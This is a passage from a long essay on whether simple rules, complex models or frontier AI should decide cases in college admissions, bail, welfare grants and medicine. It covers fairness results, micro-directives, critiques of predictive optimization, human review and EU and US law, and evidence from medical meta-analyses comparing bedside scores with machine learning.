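| Weak | Weak | 10% | 20 | 35 |

The college has 60 places. If it looks only at grades, 100 applicants tie for them, so it has to draw lots. The next table compares that policy with some others, using average results wherever the college draws lots.

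| How the college fills its places | Graduates | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lots among everyone with strong grades | 42 | 24 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and essays first, then lots among the others with strong grades | 44 | 30 |
| Everyone with strong grades and a strong essay | 54 | 20 |
| Advantaged applicants with strong grades | 44 | 0 |

The second policy beats the first on both counts. The main theorem is that any simple rule can be improved in this way. Some other rule does at least as well on accuracy and on the share of disadvantaged people admitted, whatever the number of places, and does strictly better on both for some number of places.

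The last policy illustrates their other theorem. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its prediction of whether they will graduate. If it stops reading them, group helps predict what the essay would have shown. Among applicants with strong grades, about 73% of the advantaged would graduate, compared with 65% of the disadvantaged. A college that cares only about graduation therefore gains a reason to discriminate against disadvantaged applicants.

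Something similar may have happened in hiring. Some American localities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after the bans. One explanation is that employers used race to guess at the records they could no longer see.

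But the theorem does not show that a fuller model is fairer than a simple rule. In the invented example, reading everyone's essay produces the most graduates but admits fewer disadvantaged students than looking at grades alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with the same pattern. The policy that improves on grades alone in both respects treats applicants with identical records differently depending on their group. That may be lawful if the group is defined by living in a poor region, but often is not if it is defined by a protected attribute such as race. Some simple rules can be improved only by treating people with identical records differently, for instance by drawing lots among them.

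The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average in one group. The paper includes a case where ignoring a variable favours the group with the lower average. It also leaves open whether the result holds for weighted sums that can give almost every person a different total. But a score like CURB-65 has only six possible totals, so it groups unlike people together. A more general version of the theorem appears to cover such scores if they ignore group membership and people with higher totals have higher average risk.

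Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the simple rule with the best alternative someone could build if they knew everyone's true value. No frontier model has that information, so a hospital still has to measure whether a real model would be fairer than its current score. Their second theorem also gives a reason to worry about letting models decide cases. Any model that is optimized only for accuracy and lacks some relevant fact can become more accurate by inferring a person's group from a name or an address. A rule that uses only grades can't do this.

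### A separate instruction for each person

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards assumed that lawmakers had to choose when to decide what the law requires. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Casey and Niblett (2017) argue that this choice will become unnecessary once machines can make predictions with little effort. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would turn it into a huge catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command for that situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard.

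Elsewhere they compare the idea to traffic control. A yield sign works like a standard, because drivers have to judge when it is safe to go. A stop sign is a crude rule that makes everyone stop, even on an empty road. A smart traffic light responds to the traffic by showing each driver red or green, and drivers don't need to understand the program behind it.

Letting people ask the model about their case in advance partly answers the complaint that they can't look up how a complex model will treat them. A man on bail who wants to visit his sister in another state could ask the model before he leaves whether he may go. Advance notice is less useful in an emergency department, because a 71-year-old patient can't change her age or blood pressure to suit the rule.

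But micro-directives need an exact goal. If lawmakers tell a machine only to minimise road deaths, the best speed limit is zero, so they also have to say how many minutes of travel are worth a given risk of death. Casey and Niblett accept that this will be hard where people disagree about what a law is for, as they do about criminal sentences. A simple rule can avoid the problem, because lawmakers can agree on a limit of 55 miles an hour for different reasons.

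*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, a law review article, doubts that most law can become software, because legal language is often ambiguous and flexible and code aims to remove both qualities. This objection is stronger against a fixed catalogue than against a frontier model, which can interpret ordinary language. But a frontier model might answer yes when the man on bail asks on Monday and no when the police ask on Friday. He has the certainty of a rule only if the first answer binds the court, even when that answer was a mistake.

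A more modest view is that computation changes the balance between rules and standards without ending the trade-off. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that standards and judge-made law adapt better to new situations but leave people less certain about how they will apply. As computers get better at searching past cases and predicting outcomes, that uncertainty shrinks and standards become more attractive. This still favours more case-by-case judgement, but judges could make the decisions while people use models only to predict them.

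### Delegating the choice of rule

Supporters of letting models decide cases can also argue that a model still influences decisions when it only designs the rule. Suppose a hospital asks a frontier model for a five-item score that predicts deaths. Hundreds of scores may do this about equally well, and the model proposes one that gives a point for age and none for living alone. Doctors apply it correctly for years. If a frail 60-year-old is sent home, as the score recommends, and dies there, a review of the case finds no error. The model influenced that decision by choosing this score over the others, but no review of a single case would show it.

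When a model decides cases, a strange recommendation can alert the doctor who reads it. But a slight bias spread over thousands of recommendations is no easier to see in any one of them than in a written score. The score stays fixed, so people can find out whom it disadvantages by running it on old records alongside other scores that predict equally well, provided that someone other than the model that designed it chooses the alternatives.

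## The case for keeping people in charge, and for mixed arrangements

Whether a hospital or court uses a simple rule or a frontier model, the prediction usually determines the outcome unless someone overrides it. Some critics think either approach delegates too much. Before an agency chooses between a checklist and a model, they want it to justify using a prediction to decide what happens to someone.

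### Against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They call this predictive optimization and use college admissions to illustrate it. A college that admits everyone with a certain test score and one extracurricular activity is following a rule that its staff wrote. If it trains a model to copy its admissions officers, it is automating their judgement. If it trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, it is using predictive optimization.

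By this definition, even a rule that a nurse can apply by hand may be predictive optimization. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis probably qualifies, because a program tested how well the checklist's lines predicted death. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear for very simple models, and they say their criticism applies more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition.

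Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. The eight include COMPAS and a tool that a Pennsylvania county uses to choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each one in all eight systems. Much of that evidence comes from similar tools or from their own analysis, and they deliberately picked systems with serious consequences, so the result is weaker for predictive systems in general.

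Most of the objections apply to a simple rule about as much as to a complex model. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. A score can accurately predict which defendants will miss court, but a judge who sees only the score won't know that a reminder would have brought some of them in. Acting on a prediction can also make it false, which *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* calls a self-defeating prophecy. That could have happened if doctors had sent asthma patients home because the pneumonia network ranked them as low-risk.

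Another objection is that designers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they predict a substitute. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A three-line rule that predicts arrests has this problem as much as a neural network does.

Rules, even simple ones, can also fail when people use them somewhere new. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is a points score simple enough to work out by hand. It draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

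Simplicity doesn't remove conflicts between definitions of fairness either. Suppose a score rates people as high or low risk, and in each of two groups, 60% of those rated high and 20% of those rated low are later arrested. In the first group, 50 of 100 people are rated high. In the second, 20 of 100 are. Among people who are not later arrested, the score wrongly flags 20 of 60 in the first group (33%) and 8 of 72 in the second (11%). A rating implies the same chance of arrest in both groups, but the false alarm rate is three times as high in the first.

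Some social outcomes are also hard for anyone to predict, since people sometimes commit crimes on the spur of the moment. This objection applies to both simple and complex models, but it weakens the case for complex ones, because extra detail can't help much when little about the outcome is predictable. Wang and colleagues think physical and biological systems are more predictable, so the objection is weaker for a pneumonia score.

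Gaming may be a worse problem for simple rules, because people can learn the cut-offs. A formula can also create bad incentives even if nobody sets out to cheat. One proposal for allocating kidneys ranked patients partly by how long they would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys.

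Simplicity largely answers only one of the objections, that people can't contest the decision. None of the eight systems offered a satisfactory way to do so, which is why Wang and colleagues suggest replacing complex models with simple ones. But someone still has to hear the appeals, which takes up some of the time the rule saves.

### What would replace the prediction

Wang and colleagues want developers to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. They would demand more from a court that jails people than from a travel agency that decides who gets an advertisement, because defendants can't choose a different court.

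Wang and colleagues' alternatives include simple rules that people write through public debate. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to categories of people, such as older people and health workers. Predicted risk was one reason for these choices, but health workers also went early because many people thought they had earned it. Anyone could see which category they were in and argue that the order was unfair. Wang and colleagues would also allow a mixed approach, in which people use statistical predictions to help define the categories. A frontier model could help define them too, provided that people decide what the rule is for and treat accuracy as only one of its aims.

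Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries for scarce places or grants, with a draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. An institution that uses a lottery openly admits that nobody can predict well enough to rank the candidates. But Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail.

If a court stops using its risk score, a judge still has to guess which defendants will return to court, and may guess badly. In the Texas bail study, Manchanda and colleagues found that the same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

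### People for the exceptions

People can stay in charge without deciding every case from scratch. Manchanda and colleagues, who include Garrett and Rudin, argue that courts always need people because a rule or the data about a person can be wrong, and a case can be unusual.

Their own data suggest that this is common. About 18% of the bail rulings did not fit any of the small decision trees that best described the magistrate who made them. The researchers read the records of 100 of these cases, and every one involved a form error, information from outside the county or a detail missing from the database. One defendant had missed court but said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and the magistrate released him. A score that adds points for missed court dates would have counted the absence against him.

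The 18% is only a rough guide to how often a court would need to override a rule. The trees modeled magistrates' decisions rather than who would return to court, and some of the mismatches came from clerical errors in recording the ruling. The study also did not test whether the magistrates' exceptions turned out well.

A person can correct a mistake only if they can find it. Garrett and Rudin describe software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. Lawyers and judges were present throughout, but they could not see how the program worked until a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code. Concerns about the program's accuracy then came to light, and the office stopped using it.

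### One benefit claim under three arrangements

In several mixed arrangements, a rule or model decides most cases and people decide the difficult ones. For example, a European city might give emergency rent grants to households that meet at least three of four conditions. One applicant might be a warehouse worker who shares custody of his daughter.

| Condition | What his documents show | Met? |
|---|---|---|
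| Income under €1,500 last month | €1,620, including €200 of one-off holiday pay | No |
| Rent above 40% of income | €700, or 43% | Yes |
| A child living at home | His daughter stays four nights a week, but her school lists her mother's address | No, if the clerk goes by the school's list |
| Written notice of unpaid rent | A letter from his landlord | Yes |

**A rule can decide by default, with a person handling exceptions.** A clerk fills in the checklist, counts two conditions and refuses the grant. The man asks for a review, and a caseworker sees that his usual income is €1,420 and awards it. The caseworker can change the outcome only if the man asks. If the rule wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 claimants and a third of those 60 ask for a review, caseworkers can correct at most 20 of the mistakes. The city has to test the rule on past claims, check that caseworkers treat similar people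 alike, and find out which refused claimants never ask for a review.

**A model that fills in a fixed rule.** A model reads the documents and answers the four questions, and the checklist counts the answers. The model finds the custody agreement and answers that the child lives at home, so the man gets the grant. After an update, the model might go by the school's list instead, and he would be refused even though the rule hadn't changed. The model's reading can therefore change the outcome, and so can whoever writes its instructions about what "living at home" means.

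The city would need to audit those answers as well as the rule. Staff could complete a random sample of forms without seeing the model's answers, then compare their answers with the model's. If the model gets each answer right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 19% of forms contain at least one error. Many of these errors won't matter, but a claimant who meets exactly three conditions loses the grant if the model misses one of them. The advantage is that a claimant can dispute a particular answer, which is easier than disputing a model's overall verdict on the claim.

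**A rule decides, and a model flags doubtful cases.** The clerk applies the checklist and gets two, as before, but a model also reads the file. It flags the holiday pay and sends the claim to a caseworker before the refusal goes out. The model cannot award or refuse a grant, but it affects who gets a second look. If it flags 100 files in every 1,000, including 45 of the 60 wrongful refusals, caseworkers can correct more than twice as many mistakes as they could by waiting for people to ask.

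Mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in the files the model does not flag, so auditors need to check a random sample of those as well. What the model flags also matters, because if it flags only suspicious payments, reviews will mostly take grants away. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Wang and colleagues report that many of the decisions rested on incorrect data and that the parents had no recourse.

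A flag can also put pressure on the person who reviews it. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post on the health-care blog Nonalgorithmic, describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient who was suing. That rose to 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 49% if the readers also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. A reviewer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to go along with a flag. Caseworkers could record their own view before they see the model's, and the city could publish how often the model's flags are wrong.

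For this grant, flagging looks like the best of the three, because the mistakes come from facts that the checklist leaves out and that a caseworker can settle quickly. Having the model fill in the answers makes more sense if the city receives far more documents than its clerks can read.

### What European law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to avoid decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The city would probably need such a law before it could refuse grants automatically.

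The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

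The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the agency producing the score now has to comply with Article 22, as well as the lender. The court also treated the article as a general prohibition, so people are protected even if they never invoke it, according to another law firm's note, Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

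Article 22 applies to automated decisions, however simple the calculation. It would probably apply if the city's computer counted the four conditions and sent out refusals, but probably not if a clerk filled in the form and counted the answers on paper. When a model supplies the answers and the clerk nearly always accepts them, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the model's output may count as the decision, though the court ruled only on probability scores. A flag is less likely to count if the caseworker really does decide.

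Article 22 does not mention who designed the rule, so if a clerk applied a checklist written by a frontier model, it would treat the decision the same way as if the city council had written the checklist. These provisions may change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

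The EU's AI Act comes closer to making coverage depend on who wrote the rule. As adopted in 2024, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A paper checklist is not machine-based, so it falls outside the definition even if a frontier model proposed it. For software, the Act's preamble excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". It is less clear whether this exclusion applies to a program running a checklist that a model proposed and people approved. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 also covers the AI Act.

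### What American law covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets several conditions, including that they can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A program that calculates CURB-65 should easily meet the review condition, because a doctor can redo the sum. A frontier model's advice is a harder case, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the advice. The review condition applies in the same way whether a person or a model devised the score.

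American constitutional law also protects people when the government wants to take their liberty or property. Garrett told Duke Law School (2026) that they are entitled to "meaningful notice and an opportunity to be heard", and that a black box gives them no notice. By that argument, a readable checklist would be better than a black box, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

Utah has gone further than the FDA in specifying what a human reviewer must do. The state lets companies test medical AI under temporary agreements that waive some of its rules. In one pilot, a system made by Doctronic helps renew prescriptions. According to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request in November 2026, and the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot in April. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots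 for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft law that sorts clinical AI into three types by what it does before a clinician decides. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a clinician approves it. Directive systems act first, under an approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic reports that the last two types could operate only under one of the state's temporary agreements.

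The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. It lists five practices that do not count:

- reviewing some of the outputs and skipping the rest
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- making sure only that the software worked or that nobody left part of a form blank
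- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving the clinician so many cases, or so little time or information, that they can't judge each one.

The draft covers only clinical AI, but the list is also a useful test for the rent grant. A clerk who only checks that the model has answered all four questions has not reviewed the claim. In a hospital, a model that reads the notes and fills in the confusion item of CURB-65 would probably be assistive if the doctor checks that answer for each patient. A model that only flags doubtful discharges would probably also be assistive, because it takes no clinical action.

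Hospitals would also have to record each AI tool's version and class, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, whom they tell when it fails and who answers legal claims. These requirements do not cover a score that a model designed months ago and that doctors now work out by hand. If a system acts before review, the draft makes whoever controls it, including its developer, liable for malpractice. The draft does not appear to say whether a developer is liable when a hospital adopts a bad score that the developer's model proposed.

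Some federal rules have applied more broadly. An anti-discrimination rule that took effect in July 2024 covers clinical algorithms as well as AI, according to the law firm Benesch, so a hospital could not assume a score was exempt because it was simple. Another rule requires certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

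## How much accuracy simple rules lose in medicine

A hospital that uses a short score because its doctors can understand it may miss patients a larger model would have caught. For many medical predictions the loss of accuracy is small, and psychologists found one reason for this before machine learning became common.

### Adding facts with equal weights

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes published *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. To predict an outcome from several facts, statisticians normally use regression, which finds the weight for each fact that best fits past cases. Dawes instead put the facts on a common scale, with higher numbers always meaning that the outcome was more likely, and added them up with equal weights.

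One of his examples used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The equal-weight total had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.38 for regression, tested on students whose records were not used to calculate its weights, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. Equal weights were also slightly more accurate than regression in two comparisons on students' grades. Regression was more accurate at telling psychosis from neurosis in 861 psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights, but there it had far more data from which to learn the weights.

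Equal weights lose little accuracy because the total they give is usually close to the ideal one. Suppose the ideal weights for three unrelated facts are 3, 2 and 1, and the ideal total has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. The equal-weight total has a correlation of about 0.93 with the ideal total, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.93 × 0.50, or 0.46. If the facts are correlated, as age and kidney function are, the loss is usually even smaller. Regression has to estimate its weights from past patients, and if there are few of them, errors in the estimates can easily lower the correlation by more than 0.04.

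CURB-65 weights its items equally, as Dawes did, but it also turns each measurement into a yes or a no. Dawes kept the full measurements, so his result does not cover the information lost that way. His method also needs someone to choose facts that matter and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. A frontier model that drafts a score has to get both of these right, even if it never calculates a weight.

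### How random outcomes help simple rules

Rudin's argument from noise is more general than Dawes's because it also covers decision trees and other kinds of model. Noise is the part of an outcome that no record could have predicted, such as a fall that sends someone back to hospital. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument step by step.

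Noise makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart. Suppose rule A misclassifies 10% of patients and rule B misclassifies 14%. If chance then reverses the outcome for one patient in five, the error rates rise to 26% and 28.4%, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. The error rates are also measured less precisely. In a test on 500 patients, the standard error of rule A's error rate rises from 1.3 points to 2.0.

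Noise in the data reduces the accuracy of complex models more than simple ones, because complex models have more ways to fit chance patterns. A deep decision tree can treat features that three recovered patients happened to share as signs of recovery. It then predicts well for the patients it was fitted to and worse for new ones. An analyst who tests models on patients left out of the fitting will notice this and switch to a simpler kind of model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process by adding noise to four data sets and using such a test to choose the depth of a decision tree. The best tree became shallower as they added more noise.

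Semenova and colleagues measured what share of all possible trees, or of all possible weighted sums, were good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Across 19 data sets, that share fell as they allowed deeper trees or more variables. Each extra level of a tree adds many useless questions, so the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. They also proved this result for decision trees, provided that every endpoint of a good tree classifies clearly more people correctly than incorrectly and that some of the available facts are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves.

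*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a condition under which good simple models must exist. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, meaning one that gives similar answers. If the good complex models are numerous and varied enough to form ten separate clusters, each at least as wide as that distance, then each cluster contains a simple model. At least ten good simple models therefore exist, even if nobody has found them yet.

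In the 2024 paper that shares its title with Rudin's INFORMS keynote, she and her colleagues illustrate this with the credit data from the 2018 contest. Seven methods, including a neural network and a random forest, correctly classified 70% to 74% of borrowers. A single decision tree with seven endpoints correctly classified 72%.

The argument assumes that simple models can come close to complex ones, which is plausible for a shallow tree standing in for a deep one but less so for a three-item checklist. Semenova and colleagues say the support for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. Much of the noise in those experiments was artificial, because the researchers reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes at random.

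The number of patients matters too. In one formula for how much worse a model may do on new cases, doubling the number of patients cancels out a doubling of the variance from noise. A research group with 300 patients therefore has a strong reason to keep its model simple, while a national health service with 15 million records has much less reason to, because it can separate real patterns from coincidences.

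Rudin also accepts, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, that problems with little noise may have fewer good models than noisy problems do. Whether a photograph contains a chair does not depend on chance, so a model that has learned enough about chairs can be right nearly every time. She regards image recognition and language as problems of this kind, and most predictions about people's futures as noisy.

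### Fitting a rule to patients or to a model

A hospital could also try to simplify a complex model by fitting a simple rule to its answers. Rudin and her colleagues warn that this usually does lose accuracy, because a model's answers contain no noise. The same record always gets the same answer, so the rule has to reproduce every detail of a complicated pattern to match the model.

Suppose a complex model estimates a 55% risk of readmission for 100 patients and a 45% risk for another 100. It predicts that everyone in the first group will return to hospital and nobody in the second will. A simple rule that can't distinguish the groups predicts that all 200 will return. The rule agrees with the model on only half the patients, so it looks like a useless copy.

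If the model's risks are correct, 55 patients in the first group return and 45 in the second. The complex model then predicts 110 of the 200 outcomes correctly, and the simple rule predicts 100. They disagree on half the patients, yet the simple rule is only five percentage points less accurate. If every outcome had matched the complex model's prediction, the difference would have been 50 points.

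A hospital might ask a frontier model to condense its own judgement into a checklist. If the hospital then tests the checklist by how often it agrees with the model, it may reject one that predicts patients' outcomes almost as well as the model does. Testing the checklist on what happened to past patients avoids that mistake.

### Regression and machine learning

Most medical studies of this question compare machine learning with logistic regression, which weights each fact, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A regression is easier to read than a random forest, but it may have thirty terms with decimal weights, and few doctors could calculate it at a bedside. These studies therefore test whether modeling more complicated patterns improves predictions, rather than how much accuracy is lost by using a five-item score with whole-number points.

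For several years, the standard reference was a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 71 studies comparing machine learning with logistic regression. In comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found an average difference of zero, with an uncertainty equivalent to about 0.03 in either direction for a model with an AUROC of 0.75. In those with a high risk of bias, machine learning performed better by the equivalent of about 0.06. Part of the apparent advantage of complex models may therefore have come from poorly designed tests.

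Reviews from 2025 and 2026 report more mixed results. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 studies of problems in pregnancy and compared each study's best machine-learning model with its best logistic regression. It found no significant difference in predicting premature birth or babies who were small for their gestational age, but machine learning predicted stillbirth better.

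Picking the best model in each study tends to favour whichever type of model was tried more often, and 1,163 of the 1,439 models in the review used machine learning. Almost all the studies also had a high risk of bias, and only 11 of the 90 reported external validation. The stillbirth result may still be real, but a hospital would want to see it repeated on new patients.

Machine learning appears to have a clearer advantage over regression in predicting leaks after gastric cancer surgery, but the difference was not statistically significant and there were only two machine-learning studies. These leaks occur where surgeons join the remaining ends of the digestive tract after removing part or all of the stomach. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, combined results from external validation and found an AUROC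 of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression.

Judging by the review's list of models, those two appear to be a random forest with an AUROC of 0.78 and a regression with 0.871. The regression used LASSO, a method that automatically drops less useful variables, and kept only four. It also used information from the first three days after surgery. Across the review, models that used information from after surgery averaged 0.843, and models without it averaged 0.748. The apparent advantage of machine learning may therefore come largely from a short regression that had later information.

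For stroke, by contrast, regression models scored slightly higher on average than machine-learning models. Doctors can remove a clot from a blocked artery in the brain, but many patients still cannot live independently three months later. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean AUROC of 0.83 for four regression models that predict this outcome and 0.81 for 18 machine-learning models.

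That comparison is weak evidence for regression. The models came from different studies with different patients, and Chen and colleagues lacked enough information to combine them properly. The regression average also seems to include some results from the same patients used to fit the models. For example, one regression was included with an AUROC of 0.78, but its AUROC on test patients was only 0.56.

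*Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* reviews predictions made after a heart attack. Complex models did very well on the patients used to fit them, but on validation patients they scored 0.76, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression, on a measure closely related to AUROC.

These reviews give no strong reason to expect a complex model to beat regression on ordinary medical records. They don't rule out an advantage for some outcomes, but many of the studies are of low quality, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

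### Scores that doctors can work out by hand

Simple rules face a harder test when they must be scores simple enough to use at a bedside. A fair comparison between such a score and an AI model must use the same patients and the same outcome for both. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, which covers patients with sepsis in intensive care, applied this condition and compared each AI model with the best conventional score available for the same patients.

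*Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (Sharma, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for hospital readmissions in Australia. It used records of 5,371 admissions, of which 1,024 led to an unplanned return within 30 days. The simple method was LACE, a points score from 0 to 19 based on the length of the stay, whether the admission was urgent, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. The other methods could use 32 facts about each patient.

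| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LACE, worked out by hand | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 |
| LASSO regression | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.60 |
| Neural network | 0.60 |
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.55 |

The hand-worked score lost almost no accuracy here, but none of the methods predicted well. LACE classed 2,206 patients as high-risk, and about 25% of them returned, compared with 15% of the rest. It missed nearly half of the patients who returned. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it should use no prediction at all, or that it needs better information. Sharma and colleagues mention an earlier study of older patients with heart failure in which XGBoost reached 0.80 and outperformed regression. That study had more detailed laboratory results and measures of physical activity.

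Other scores calculated by hand have done much worse than machine learning. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* combined four studies of deaths among heart attack patients after doctors reopened their blocked arteries. The machine-learning models had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the conventional scores.

A gap of 0.09 could matter a great deal to patients. If each method flagged 20 of every 100 survivors, the conventional score would flag about 62 of every 100 patients who die, and the machine-learning model about 79. These figures assume that each method's scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients who die and patients who survive. But results varied widely among the four studies, and the machine-learning group seems to include a logistic regression, so complexity may not explain the whole gap.

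The difference looks even larger for predicting whether patients can come off a ventilator. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients* (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.88 for conventional machine-learning methods and 0.58 for a bedside index, which divides the number of breaths a minute by the volume of each breath. The index is a single ratio, so it is a weak test of what simple rules can do. Its uncertainty interval is also wide, running from 0.19, which is far worse than guessing, to 0.89.

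The machine-learning results also have problems. Nearly all came from internal tests, and researchers built each of the six best models with data from fewer than 250 patients. Still, tree-based models averaged 0.92 and linear models only 0.67. The linear estimate is very uncertain, but the gap may mean that this task depends on combinations of facts that a simple sum misses.

Comparing an old score with a new model also confuses the effect of complexity with the effect of age. Researchers usually fit the new model to patients from their own hospital, while the score may come from another country and another decade. *Acute pancreatitis*, a review, cites an average AUROC of 0.88 for machine learning in that disease, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for conventional scores. It also lists a logistic regression, developed on 700 patients, that reached about 0.87 on 194 outside patients. A newer model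 that is still fairly simple may therefore be able to close most of the gap.

The evidence suggests that a well-built score often loses only a few hundredths of AUROC compared with a complex model that uses the same variables. Losses near 0.1 or more tend to appear when an old score or a single ratio is compared with a model that is trained on local data and uses many more variables. Before replacing a score with a model, a hospital should therefore try building a new score from its own records. If the new score is still far less accurate than the model, the hospital has much better evidence that simplicity is causing the loss.

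### When a study finds no difference

Many of these studies report no significant difference between methods, but that does not show the methods are equally good. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (Juković, Stošić and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this problem. It compared six methods, including logistic regression, using records of 78 patients in Serbia who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.870 to 0.885.

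The largest gap was 0.015. Juković and colleagues calculated that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.031, so it would often miss smaller gaps. They conclude that their result does not show the methods are equivalent.

A gap of 0.03 in AUROC can still matter when a disease is common and serious. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, and with 20 false alarms per 100 healthy patients, a method with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 54 of every 100 cases, while one with an AUROC of 0.78 catches about 60.

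Even a study of thousands of patients may not settle whether a simple rule is less accurate. In the Australian study, regression scored 0.01 higher than LACE, but the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from 0.026 in favour of LACE to 0.046 in favour of regression. Smaller studies can be almost uninformative. *Machine learning‐based prediction of atrial fibrillation in patients with atrial high‐rate episodes* found no significant difference between a machine-learning model and the clinical scores, but the interval for one of those scores ran from 0.49 to 0.96.

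To show that a simple rule is good enough, researchers need to decide beforehand how much loss they would accept. If they chose 0.02, they would need enough patients to rule out any larger loss. The Australian results would fail that test because they do not rule out a loss of 0.046 compared with regression.

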